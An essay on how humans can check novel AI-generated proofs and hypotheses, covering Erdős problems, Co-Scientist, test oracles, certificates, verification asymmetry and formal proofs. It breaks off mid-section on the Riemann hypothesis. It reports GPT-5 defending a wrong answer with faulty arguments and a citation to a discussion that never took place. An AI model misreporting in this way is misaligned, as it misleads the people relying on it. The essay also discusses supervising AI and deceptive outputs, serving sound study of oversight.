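# Whether humans can check new explanations produced by AI, and where checking fails

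## What it means to check an explanation that has no answer key

Checking an answer usually means comparing it with another answer. A teacher marks an exam against a key, and most tests of AI models score the output against solutions that people wrote beforehand. A solution already accepted as correct and used for comparison is called a *reference answer*. Since about 2025, AI systems have produced a growing number of proofs, hypotheses and theories that have no reference answer, because nobody had solved the problem before. In mathematics, they include answers to small puzzles about whole numbers and a refutation, announced by OpenAI in May 2026, of a well-known geometry conjecture from 1946. *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a Google DeepMind essay on AI in research, describes an imbalance in science in which AI agents produce many ideas cheaply, while testing them remains slow and expensive.

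How much a person can check without a reference answer depends on what they want to confirm and how new the answer is.

### Claims, explanations and understanding

A *claim* is a statement for which somebody offers an explanation. An *explanation* is an account of why the claim is true, such as a readable proof, a biological mechanism or a physical theory. A claim can be true even if the explanation offered for it is wrong, though people tend to judge the two together. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years, until Percy Heawood drew a map on which Kempe's argument fails. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that the claim was true, using a computer to work through more than a thousand cases.

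Heawood tested an explanation and found that it failed. Appel and Haken confirmed the claim with a sound explanation, but it was so long, and its details so dull, that many mathematicians complained they still couldn't see why four colours suffice. They lacked *understanding*, which means grasping why a claim holds well enough to restate, apply and extend the reasons. Testing an explanation, confirming a claim and understanding why it holds are therefore separate achievements, and a person can manage the first two without the third.

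Confirming that a claim is true does little to show that the explanation offered for it is sound, although a sound proof does establish its claim. Someone who tested Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem in the 1880s by colouring maps would have found four colours sufficient every time, without discovering the mistake in the proof.

Outside mathematics, the gap can last much longer. Carter's *The Legibility Problem* gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken over more than 70 years. It works, but scientists still do not fully know how. To confirm an explanation in such a case, researchers have to show that one mechanism produces the effect and that its rivals do not, which is much harder than showing that the effect exists.

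### Retrieval, recombination and new concepts

An AI model learns from a *training corpus*, the text and data that its developers give it. A result is *outside the corpus* if it neither appears in the corpus nor merely restates something there. Many systems also search the web while they work, so they can find an old answer after training. For a checker, this is equivalent to the answer being in the corpus.

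The best-documented examples concern the questions of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996 and left thousands of problems scattered through papers and letters. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website, which AI companies and amateurs then used as a test. Some of the results were *retrieval*, the return of something already written down, which can impress a person who has not read the source. For example, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) traces Problem #397 to the third question on the first day of China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

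*Recombination* joins known ideas into a result that nobody had stated. Problem #728, an open problem about when certain numbers divide others, was solved with familiar methods. Recombination predates language models. In 1986 Don Swanson connected papers on fish oil and blood viscosity with papers on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, and reached a hypothesis that no publication contained (King, 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*). Recombination can also produce excellent mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model refuted Erdős's conjecture on unit distances, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper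 to a leading journal without hesitation.

The remaining possibility is a *new concept*, an idea for which the literature has no term. King says the field has not yet resolved how a machine can change the language in which it represents a problem and invent concepts that its designers never specified. Carter expects AI systems to invent such concepts eventually, and thinks they may not correspond to human concepts at all.

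The checker's task depends on whether the explanation is a retrieval, a recombination or a new concept. For a retrieval, an answer key exists and somebody has to find it. The parts of a recombination are familiar, so experts can concentrate on how they fit together. A new concept is harder to check because experts must first work out what the claim means.

### Ten "solutions" in October 2025

It is hard to tell retrieval from the rest, and the best-known failure to do so happened inside a leading AI company. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) includes a first-hand account by the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke. The episode began with Problem #339, which Erdős had raised in a 100-page joint paper with many other problems. About 700 later works cite that paper, so searching them by hand for a solution would have taken a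 very long time. GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, found one on the first attempt from a screenshot of Bloom's page. Sawhney and Sellke then asked GPT-5 to look for a published solution to every problem marked "open", despite the label, and located solutions to ten.

The first public report was accurate. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck wrote on 12 October that the model had "solved" #339 by finding that somebody else had solved it 20 years before. Within days Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, was describing the model's results as "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes his explanation of what his label meant: "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it." Weil deleted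 the post. The Decoder reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing".

The mathematics was correct. The ten claims were settled, and the proofs were in print. The error was in a further claim about where the answers came from, and the only evidence for it was a label based only on what one man had read.

The backlash was also slightly overstated. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them. That is close to the truth for most of the ten problems. But Problem #515 asks about integrals of |*f*|<sup>−λ</sup> along a path to infinity, and the 1984 paper that settles it deals with integrals of *e*<sup>−*F*</sup> for a broader class of functions *F*. It mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. A reader has to notice that setting *F* = λ log |*f*|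 turns one expression into the other. For Problem #750, where the result is partial, the old paper shows that certain graphs with *m* vertices always contain a piece, with a fraction 1 − ε of the vertices, that splits into two sides with no edges inside either side. Erdős had wanted a set of about half the vertices with no edges among them. GPT-5 pointed out, unprompted, that the larger of the two sides is such a set. This step is easy, but the old paper did not contain it, so some results on the list are retrieval and others involve some recombination.

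### How researchers test for novelty

After October 2025, Bloom and others, including the mathematician Terence Tao, began to post failed searches as well as successful ones. When several language models search for a published solution and find nothing, Sawhney and Sellke call the result a "soft certificate" that none exists. It is soft because a published solution may still exist however many searches fail, and finding one would disprove the claim to novelty.

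On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, announced that a language model had solved Problem #333 on its own, to the best of their knowledge a first. A few hours later, another user of the site found a 1977 paper in which Erdős had already solved it. In January the pair posted a solution to #728, and nobody could find an earlier one.

Experts make the same mistake. Bubeck and colleagues include a warning from Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that they had wondered about for years. The model gave an elegant proof of one half of the answer, and they found the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon of Princeton had published the full result nearly three years earlier. The model's proof was identical to Alon's, but it had cited no source. GPT-5 Pro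 found the reference in a fresh query, but they made that query only after they knew there was a source to find.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) sorts AI work on Erdős problems by what people found in the literature and when. About 60 entries had little human involvement and no comparable prior work. About 25 others looked the same until people later found comparable work. So close to three in ten of the results that first looked new have already lost some of their claim to novelty, and further searching can only raise that share for these entries. Even careful counts differ. A team led by Google DeepMind ran its system on 700 problems labelled open and reported on 13. Quanta Magazine counts four new solutions and nine forgotten ones among them, while *From Solvers to Research* counts five and eight.

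Another test is to use a result that appeared after the model's training data ends, which the model cannot have memorised. Bubeck tried this in August 2025 with a recent paper on gradient descent, the standard procedure for minimising a function by repeated small steps downhill. The paper concerns how large the steps can be while the successive values of the function still trace a convex curve, one whose drops never get bigger. Its first version proved that a step size of 1/*L* is safe, where *L* measures how sharply the slope can change, and that anything above 1.75/*L* is not. The second version proved that step sizes up to 1.75/*L* are safe. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version and asked for an improvement. After about 17 minutes it returned a correct proof for 1.5/*L*.

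The dates alone could not rule out copying, since the model could have looked up the second version. Bubeck read its reasoning traces for signs of a web search and found none. The proof also used a different argument from the published one and reached a weaker bound, and both differences are evidence against copying.

The strictest test uses results that nobody has published. For the First Proof challenge of February 2026, mathematicians set ten research problems and kept them unpublished so that no training corpus could contain them. Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system, solved six within the week allowed. It could not have retrieved the problem set itself, but the test does not show how much of each solution was already scattered across older papers. The same question arose in the most famous test of this type in biology.

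### The answer in the drawer at Imperial College

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents, built on Gemini, that generate hypotheses, criticise them, rank them in a tournament and rework the better ones. Tiago Costa and José Penadés, biologists at Imperial College London, had early access. Costa first asked it what triggers conjugation, the process by which one bacterium passes DNA directly to another. The question had been open for 70 years. Co-Scientist offered five hypotheses, but Costa recalls in The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* that testing even the favourite would have taken many months. Penadés therefore suggested giving the system a question whose answer their two laboratories had already found but not yet published.

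The question concerned phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which fits only certain bacteria. Some bacteria also carry stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which can build their own heads but not tails, yet the same cf-PICIs appear in quite different species. The laboratories had found that when a bacterium bursts, it releases the tailless heads, which pick up loose tails that various phages have left outside the cell. The tail then determines which species the assembled particle can enter.

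Co-Scientist produced its hypotheses in two days. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, report that the top-ranked one was that cf-PICIs widen their host range by interacting with the tails of diverse phages. Penadés was so startled that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, which it did not.

Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) concludes that the system could have known nothing of the result, because the researchers were withholding it over a pending patent. That is right about the result itself, but Co-Scientist had some of the ingredients. It could work from *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails*, which the laboratory had published in January 2023. The researchers had not yet seen then that the islands can take tails outside the cell.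 Penadés says in the interview that for years they assumed anything a bursting cell released was already a complete particle. Getting from the 2023 paper to the result therefore meant dropping one assumption, and it may have helped that the system did not share it. By the terms above, this is recombination of a fairly short-range sort.

The output matched the laboratory's conclusion but lacked most of the new ideas in its paper. Penadés describes the output as "just the final picture", with nothing on how heads and tails come together. It did point to two proteins, the adapter and the connector, that the laboratory had found to matter.

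Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that they chose this design because an AI-generated hypothesis can take decades to validate, while researchers with an unpublished answer can grade one at once. But this tests the system, on a single question whose answer the researchers already knew. The result is some reason to take Co-Scientist's other suggestions seriously, but Costa could not use it to determine which of the five hypotheses about conjugation was right, if any.

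The Erdős solutions were already in the public record, but the person who kept the list didn't know about them. The people who asked about the tail mechanism already knew it, though it wasn't in the public record. Whether an explanation is new depends on whose knowledge it is compared with, and most tests don't cover the whole literature. Experts gave Co-Scientist's proposals on 11 research goals 3.64 out of 5 for novelty, but they were judging only whether each idea was unpublished to the best of their knowledge. The system relies on open-access papers, and Gottweis and colleagues concede that it may miss earlier work behind paywalls.

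### The test oracle problem

Software engineers have long faced this general difficulty. To test a program, a tester gives it an input and decides whether the output is correct. Whatever the tester uses to decide is called a *test oracle*. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out, in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, that many programs have no oracle, or none that is practical to use. The plainest case is a program written to find an answer nobody knows yet. Weyuker also discussed programs with too much output to verify, and testers who wrongly believe they know the correct result. Software engineers now call this difficulty the *test oracle problem*.

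AI-generated explanations can raise all of these problems at once. When an AI proves an open conjecture, there is no known answer to compare the proof with. The output can also be too long to check. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages in which an AI generated the proof, checked it and wrote it up, and that no human has read them or ever will. Checkers can also be confident and wrong. Mathematicians generally believed Erdős's unit distance conjecture, so an examiner who used expert opinion as the answer key would have rejected the correct answer, which is that the conjecture is false.

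*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls that mistake a false alarm, and the opposite one, passing a wrong output, a miss. Guruswami and Gopalan came close to a miss. Before GPT-5 gave them Alon's proof, it repeatedly defended a wrong answer, roughly twice the true one, that was also the tempting guess. Its arguments were faulty, and it cited an online discussion that never took place. Anyone who already leaned towards the guess would have found it easy to agree.

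Weyuker offers three limited substitutes for an oracle. A tester can have a second program written independently to the same specification and compare the outputs. A difference shows that at least one program is wrong, but the two may agree because they contain the same mistake. Or the tester can run the program on simple cases with known answers and hope that it works on hard ones too, as Penadés in effect did with Co-Scientist. If neither is possible, the tester can check whether the output is at least plausible.

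Later engineers added *metamorphic testing*, which checks how a program's outputs relate to each other. A tester checking a program that computes sines may not know the sine of some awkward number *x*, but sin(*x*) must equal sin(π − *x*), so the program should return the same value for both. A mismatch proves a fault, but a match is weak evidence that the program is correct, since a program that always returned zero would also pass.

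### Checks that need no reference answer

The closest thing to an oracle for a new result is a *certificate*, an object that lets a checker confirm a claim by a fixed procedure without finding the answer again. In mathematics the most powerful kind is a *formal proof*, written so that a program can check every step against fixed rules. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses formal proofs to test AI systems on 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, so there is no answer key. A system passes a problem by proving or disproving the conjecture in Lean, a *proof assistant* (software for writing and checking formal proofs). GPT-6 Astra, one of the five AIs they evaluated, scored 3 per cent.

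Most scientific claims have no certificates, and Cory-Wright argues in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that no single framework could verify every kind. Researchers can test claims about the natural world by experiment. Gary Peltz of Stanford picked two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs blocked the scarring and neither of Peltz's helped. Nobody needed to know the answer beforehand, but in less settled fields scientists may disagree about whether an experiment worked until they agree on what it should have found. Peltz's result is also more direct evidence that the drugs help than that Co-Scientist's reason for choosing them was correct.

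Repeating a check plays the same role as Weyuker's second program. How much it helps depends on whether the checks are *independent*, meaning that their chances of missing a given error are unrelated. Price, who says he cannot verify the proofs he gets from a chatbot, gives each one to a new session and asks it to look for mistakes. This catches slips, but both sessions run on the same kind of model, so they are prone to *shared errors*, which are mistakes that several checkers miss for the same reason.

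People can also accept an answer because its source has usually been right. Carter observes that chess players do this with engine moves they cannot explain, but they can judge an engine by the results of its games. A system that proposes theories has to be tested on questions with known answers, and people must then assume that it is also reliable on questions without them.

Finally, many people can judge the same explanation. When OpenAI released its unit distance result, nine prominent mathematicians published comments on the proof's correctness and importance, and their own streamlined version of it. Open forums can do something similar for smaller results, as they did for Problem #333. But many readers can also miss a result for decades. The solution to Problem #1043 had been in print since 1961, as a side remark between two theorems that rested on an earlier paper in German. The reviewer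 for the standard index of mathematical papers passed over it, as did many other readers, until GPT-5 found it in 2025.

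## When checking an answer is easier than finding it

Solving a sudoku can take an hour, but checking a finished one takes about a minute. The solver has to try many combinations of numbers, while the checker only has to look for repeats in each row, column and box. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei uses the puzzle to introduce the idea that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Jan Leike, who has led safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic, applies the same idea to supervising AI in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*.

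The argument that people can check answers they could not discover depends on certificates. A correct answer can come with a certificate, which is evidence that passes a set checking procedure, and no wrong answer has one. The procedure is quick and requires none of the talent needed to find the answer, so a person or a simple program can accept answers from a far more capable system without trusting it.

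The reasoning is valid, and in parts of mathematics and computing the premises all hold. People disagree about how much else they cover.

### Certificates and the class NP

One way to find out whether 8,633 is prime is to divide it by each prime in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on). The first 23 primes fail before 89 divides it exactly. Someone who already has the pair 89 and 97 can confirm that 8,633 is not prime with one multiplication. The pair is called a certificate, and a certificate saves more work as the numbers grow. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody has published a method that would let an ordinary computer recover them from the product within a human lifetime.

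Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question *NP* if every "yes" has a certificate like this, one that a program can check quickly. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The class *P* contains the yes-or-no questions that a program can answer quickly from scratch. Every question in P is also in NP, because a program that can answer the question by itself needs no certificate. The P versus NP problem, which is still unsolved, is whether every question in NP is also in P.

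Problems in NP are guaranteed to have a certificate only when the answer is "yes". In *satisfiability*, one of the best-known of these problems, the task is to decide whether some way of setting a formula's variables to true or false makes the whole formula true. Anyone can confirm a "yes" by substituting a setting that works. A "no" means that every setting fails, and nobody knows a general way to certify that briefly. Similarly, one input on which a program fails proves that the program contains an error, but there is usually nothing that short to prove it contains none.

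### How hard the search is

Less has been proved about the difficulty of finding answers than people often assume. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the theory-of-computing blog Computational Complexity, Bill Gasarch gives his reasons for believing that P and NP differ. Many people have failed to find a fast algorithm for satisfiability, but he does not count this as mathematical evidence. He is more persuaded by the fact that such an algorithm would solve every problem in NP quickly, though he adds that this is still not a proof.

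In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted a stronger belief of the same kind, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* from 1999. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which the formula is a list of conditions on three variables each. With *n* variables there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> settings to try, and the hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps, for some fixed *c* greater than zero. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the AI's algorithm has an exponent of about *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), up to a constant factor. For any fixed *c* greater than zero, that is smaller than *cn* once *n* is large enough.

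"Large enough" means extremely large here. Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameters, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that even the faster version of the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses. No computer could store an input of that size. The algorithm also gives no new result for some other famous NP problems, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. OpenAI had released hundreds of other proofs earlier that month, and Fortnow (2026) noted in *Open No More* that none of them brought P versus NP any closer to a solution.

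People's ability to check answers does not depend on whether P equals NP. If the two were equal, finding answers would become easier, at least in theory, but checking them would be no harder than now.

### Checking a matrix product

A matrix is a table of numbers. The standard way to multiply two *n* by *n* matrices takes *n*<sup>3</sup> multiplications, because the product has *n*<sup>2</sup> entries and each is a sum of *n* products of pairs of numbers. For two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, that is a billion multiplications. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a matrix product without computing it again.

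Suppose a program has returned an *n* by *n* matrix *C* and claims that it equals *A* times *B*. The checker makes a list *v* of *n* numbers, tossing a coin to decide whether each is 1 or −1. They multiply *B* by *v* and then *A* by the result, and separately multiply *C* by *v*. If *C* is correct, the two results always agree. *Checking Matrix Multiplication* (Ragab, 2016) explains that this saves work because multiplying a matrix by a list takes only *n*<sup>2</sup> steps. The check needs three such multiplications, so one round for 1,000 by 1,000 matrices takes about three million steps.

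A small example shows how the check can miss an error. Let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). A faulty program returns *C*, which has the correct top row but a bottom row of (44, 51), with both entries too large by one. With *v* = (1, 1), *A*(*Bv*) is (41, 93) but *Cv* is (41, 95), so the checker catches the error. With *v* = (1, −1), both calculations give (−3, −7) because the two errors cancel, and the checker misses them.

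A single round misses a wrong product with a probability of at most one half. If *C* is wrong, at least one of its entries is wrong, and that entry gets multiplied by one particular number in *v*. If the other numbers in *v* stay the same, changing this one from 1 to −1 changes the difference between the two results, so the difference can be zero for at most one of the two choices. Twenty rounds with fresh coin tosses miss a wrong product with a probability of at most 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1 in 1,048,576. They take about 60 million multiplications, 6 per cent of the billion.

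This guarantee doesn't depend on who produced *C*, or why. The chance comes entirely from the checker's coin tosses, so even someone who designed a false matrix to pass could not improve the odds without predicting the tosses. No check comes closer to the ideal in the argument. But the check confirms only the claim, so a checker who accepts all million entries learns nothing about how the program found them.

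The billion is the count for the standard method, and faster methods exist. Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that OpenAI has proved that any method using only the four operations of arithmetic needs at least *n*<sup>2.25</sup>/2 multiplications or divisions. Since *n*<sup>2.25</sup> grows faster than *n*<sup>2</sup>, checking must take fewer operations than multiplying once the matrices are large enough. At *n* = 1,000, however, the proven minimum is only about 2.8 million, which is fewer operations than 20 rounds of checking take. Nobody has proved a bound of this kind for circuits that work on individual bits.

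Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed the general idea of a *program checker* in the late 1980s. *Lecture 10*, a set of UC Davis course notes, defines it as an algorithm that examines a program's answer to one input. The checker must accept the answer if the program is correct on every input, and must reject it with very high probability if the answer is wrong. It can also query the program further, as a checker does in an interactive proof. The notes use fast matrix multiplication to show why checkers are useful. Efficient code tends to be complicated and so more likely to contain mistakes, but a checker lets people use it anyway.

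Other programs make their answers easier for the user to check. In *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn wants programs to return a certificate with each answer that users can check easily. To show why this is needed, Mehlhorn cites Mathematica 4.2, a widely used commercial package that failed on a small optimisation problem in whole numbers.

### Wentworth and Christiano

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, thinks that examples like these come from a biased sample. He argues that people get the intuition that checking is easier than finding from problems in NP, which is by definition the class of problems with easily checked solutions. In a passage quoted under Wentworth (2024), *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he writes that they have learned only that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation".

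Wentworth's counterexample is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Anyone can write such a program, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it halts.

Critics replied that this leaves out certificates. A programmer can attach a proof that the program halts, and a client can reject any program whose proof is missing or too hard to follow. The client will reject some programs that halt but accept none that don't. This is a fair reply where an easily checked alternative exists, as it does for halting programs, but a weaker one for new explanations, where there may be only one available. For example, a mathematician who rejected the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem for being too long had no shorter one to accept.

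Sending work back is also less safe if the author wants to deceive. An attacker can hide a weakness in one line of a program, so the defender has to examine every line. Language models can help with this, according to Leike's talk. People are bad at finding bugs, but if a model points to a line and an input that makes it fail, they can easily see whether the report is correct. The reported bug is a certificate, but a person who confirms and fixes a hundred such reports still has no certificate that the program is safe, and has to rely on how thoroughly the model searched.

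Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, bases his more hopeful view on experience of research and engineering. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one. It is much easier to confirm that general relativity explains the known phenomena than it was to invent the theory, and easier to test a new chip than to build it. Christiano extends this to deception. He thinks it would be much harder to make a useless chip that looks useful under careful testing than to make a useful one, and that recognising a good argument that the chip is a fake would be easier than designing the fake.

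Wentworth answers that checkers often do not know what to look for. He expects that if he researched a random object in his house, he would usually find it worse than it needed to be in some way he had never noticed. His example is a desk with the screen at a slightly wrong angle. People adjust without thinking, and when their necks hurt hours later, they do not connect the two. Buyers can easily check that a chair is comfortable for five minutes, so manufacturers have good reason to get that right and less reason to get right what buyers cannot easily check.

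Several commenters objected that this shows only that checking is hard, and that building a better chair would still be harder than noticing what is wrong with this one. They are right about the comparison, and Christiano's examples support it across much of science. But the argument for human checking also depends on checking being easy enough for the people who have to do it. A task can be ten times easier than inventing general relativity and still be beyond almost everyone. Wentworth adds that if safety depends on a property nobody can check, that property alone can be enough to cause failure.

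Experts' habits suggest that ordinary, readable proofs often take a lot of work to check. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow says he gave up on fully understanding several major results in his field, including the original proof of the PCP theorem, although he had heard the authors lecture on them. He trusted the authors and hoped others had read the papers.

Volume makes this worse. The old comparison was between one person's effort to find a proof and another's effort to read it. When OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in one night in October 2026, people had only the reading left to do. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, passes on a proposal from a group of theory faculty to limit that reading. Hiring committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and examine more thoroughly whether the candidate understands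 them.

### Claims that take longer to check than to make

Wei, who is optimistic about easily checked problems, also describes cases where checking an answer takes as long as producing it, or longer. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Checking every factual statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. In the clearest case, anyone can propose in a few seconds that people should "eat only bison and broccoli", but finding out whether this diet is good for the general population would take years. Even a clever proposer could not supply a quick way to check the claim, because the evidence does not exist until people have lived on the diet.

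Preparation can make some checks faster, even without an answer key. A programmer with a good set of test cases can check code without reading it, and people who know what the program should do can write those cases before a working program exists.

Wei expects this to shape what AI becomes good at. His "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it, because training needs many quick, reliable verdicts. His example of an ideal task is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length one, a problem Google's AlphaEvolve system has worked on. A program can immediately check whether a proposed arrangement fits and measure how large it is. But this doesn't prove that no smaller hexagon would work, which requires a proof about every possible arrangement.

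If verifier's law is right, AI will improve fastest where people can already check answers well. In areas like diet, where answers are hard to check, developers have little reliable feedback for training AI, and users have few reliable ways to catch its mistakes.

### The NOVA model

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, use a mathematical model to show what happens to discovery as checks get worse. In the model, an AI system generates candidates, a verifier accepts or rejects them, and the system retrains on the accepted ones. The verifier accepts a valid candidate with probability *r* and an invalid one with probability δ.

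Avestimehr and colleagues give three examples of how *r* and δ vary between fields. For formal proofs in a system such as Lean, *r* is 1 and δ is 0, at least relative to the formal statement of the theorem. For new molecules, laboratory tests and simulations sometimes reject a good candidate or pass a bad one, so *r* can be below 1 and δ above 0. For hypotheses at the frontier of science, a test may need years of work or instruments that nobody has built. In the extreme case, *r* is close to 0 for the most novel ideas. The system may then propose a true hypothesis, but no test distinguishes it from the false ones, and they conclude that discovery without human help becomes essentially impossible.

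The model's most useful result concerns the fields in between. Let *M* be the share of candidates that are both valid and new, and *U* the share that are invalid. As long as repeats within a batch are rare, the invalid share of newly accepted results is about

δ*U* / (*rM* + δ*U*).

Suppose that half of all candidates are invalid, and that the verifier accepts 90 per cent of valid candidates and 1 per cent of invalid ones. If one candidate in ten is a new valid result, about 5 per cent of the newly accepted results are wrong. *M*, the share of candidates that are new and valid, falls as the easy discoveries run out. If it reaches one in a thousand, about 85 per cent of the newly accepted results are wrong, even though the verifier's error rates have not changed. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the *contamination trap*. A laboratory that judged its screening test by early successes would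 have no warning of it.

The formula makes strong assumptions. It treats discoveries as separate items drawn at random from a fixed space, which leaves out new measurements and new ways of framing a question. It also treats the verifier's decisions as independent. Avestimehr and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not capture correlated errors, and a real verifier with a blind spot would let through the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

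They look to human experts to guide the search and supply precise checks where formal ones are missing. The model, however, takes the experts' accuracy as an input. It shows how many more valid results get through if human review raises *r*, but it gives no reason to think that people can recognise a true frontier hypothesis when no test is available.

### Conceptual claims

Some claims would remain hard to check even with unlimited laboratory time. In an essay on whether AI could safely take over AI alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts fields by how people evaluate work in them. In "number go up" fields, people try to improve a clear score, such as how well a model predicts text. In "normal science", people also have to judge whether an experiment was worthwhile and what its results mean, but they can use further experiments and mathematics to correct those judgments.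 In conceptual research, people reach a view by thinking and arguing about a claim, with no experimental or mathematical result to show who was right.

Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates. He also includes parts of alignment research, such as working out how an AI system might become dangerous or planning an overall strategy to prevent it. He thinks human judgement carries some information about such questions and that these fields have made progress. But their disagreements last much longer than those in the experimental sciences, so he regards human evaluation as a comparatively weak check.

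Even when an argument can be written out as a formal proof, a person may be unable to judge whether its premises are true. The discussion under Wentworth's post includes an example. Suppose an AI gives someone a mathematical proof that a certain fridge is the best choice for them by their own long-term values. A program could check every step, but the proof must begin with a statement of those values, and the buyer may not understand their own values well enough to say whether the statement is correct. Another commenter objected that choosing a fridge isn't a problem in the mathematical sense, so theorems about NP do not apply to it. The objection is correct, so those theorems give no reason to think that people can check such choices.

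A claim that starts out conceptual can become testable. Early ideas about AI systems that deceive their developers were purely theoretical, but researchers could test some of them once more capable models existed. Carlsmith calls a claim conceptual if no such test is available by the time people have to decide whether to rely on it.

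## Machine-checked proofs: what they establish and what they leave unchecked

Formal proofs are at the opposite extreme from conceptual claims. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, in a form that people cannot realistically read. Within a day, experts were certain that the hypothesis was true because they had checked a certificate, which they could do without following the argument.

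### How a proof assistant works

An ordinary journal proof skips steps that expert readers can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, down to the basic rules of logic, so that software can check it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, shows how much work this used to take. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres, took about 20 years of human labour and runs to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is at least 3. The formal proof has 13 million lines.

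Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. They first define a number as even if it equals 2*k* for some whole number *k*. Next they write the statement that if *m* and *n* are even, so is *m* + *n*. In the proof, they take whole numbers *j* and *k* such that *m* = 2*j* and *n* = 2*k*. They then give *j* + *k* as the whole number needed for *m* + *n*, citing the rule of arithmetic that 2*j* + 2*k* = 2(*j* + *k*).

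A program called the *kernel* then checks whether the proof is valid. Lean treats each statement as a *type*, a category of objects, and each proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. If someone applies it to a proof of something else, the types do not match and the kernel rejects the result. The kernel checks even a very long argument by repeating small comparisons like this, which take no mathematical judgement.

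People seldom write these objects by hand. They use commands that search for the next few steps, or ask an AI to write the code. Mistakes in these tools do little harm, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. An author can mark a gap with "sorry", which Lean accepts provisionally, or assume an extra axiom. Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, so an honest author's gaps are easy to find.

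Most projects build on Mathlib, a shared library of Lean mathematics that experts review. Hales reports that it contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, is zero at every negative even number. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros are complex numbers with real part ½. If he was right, mathematicians can estimate, with the smallest possible margin of error, how many primes lie below any given number.

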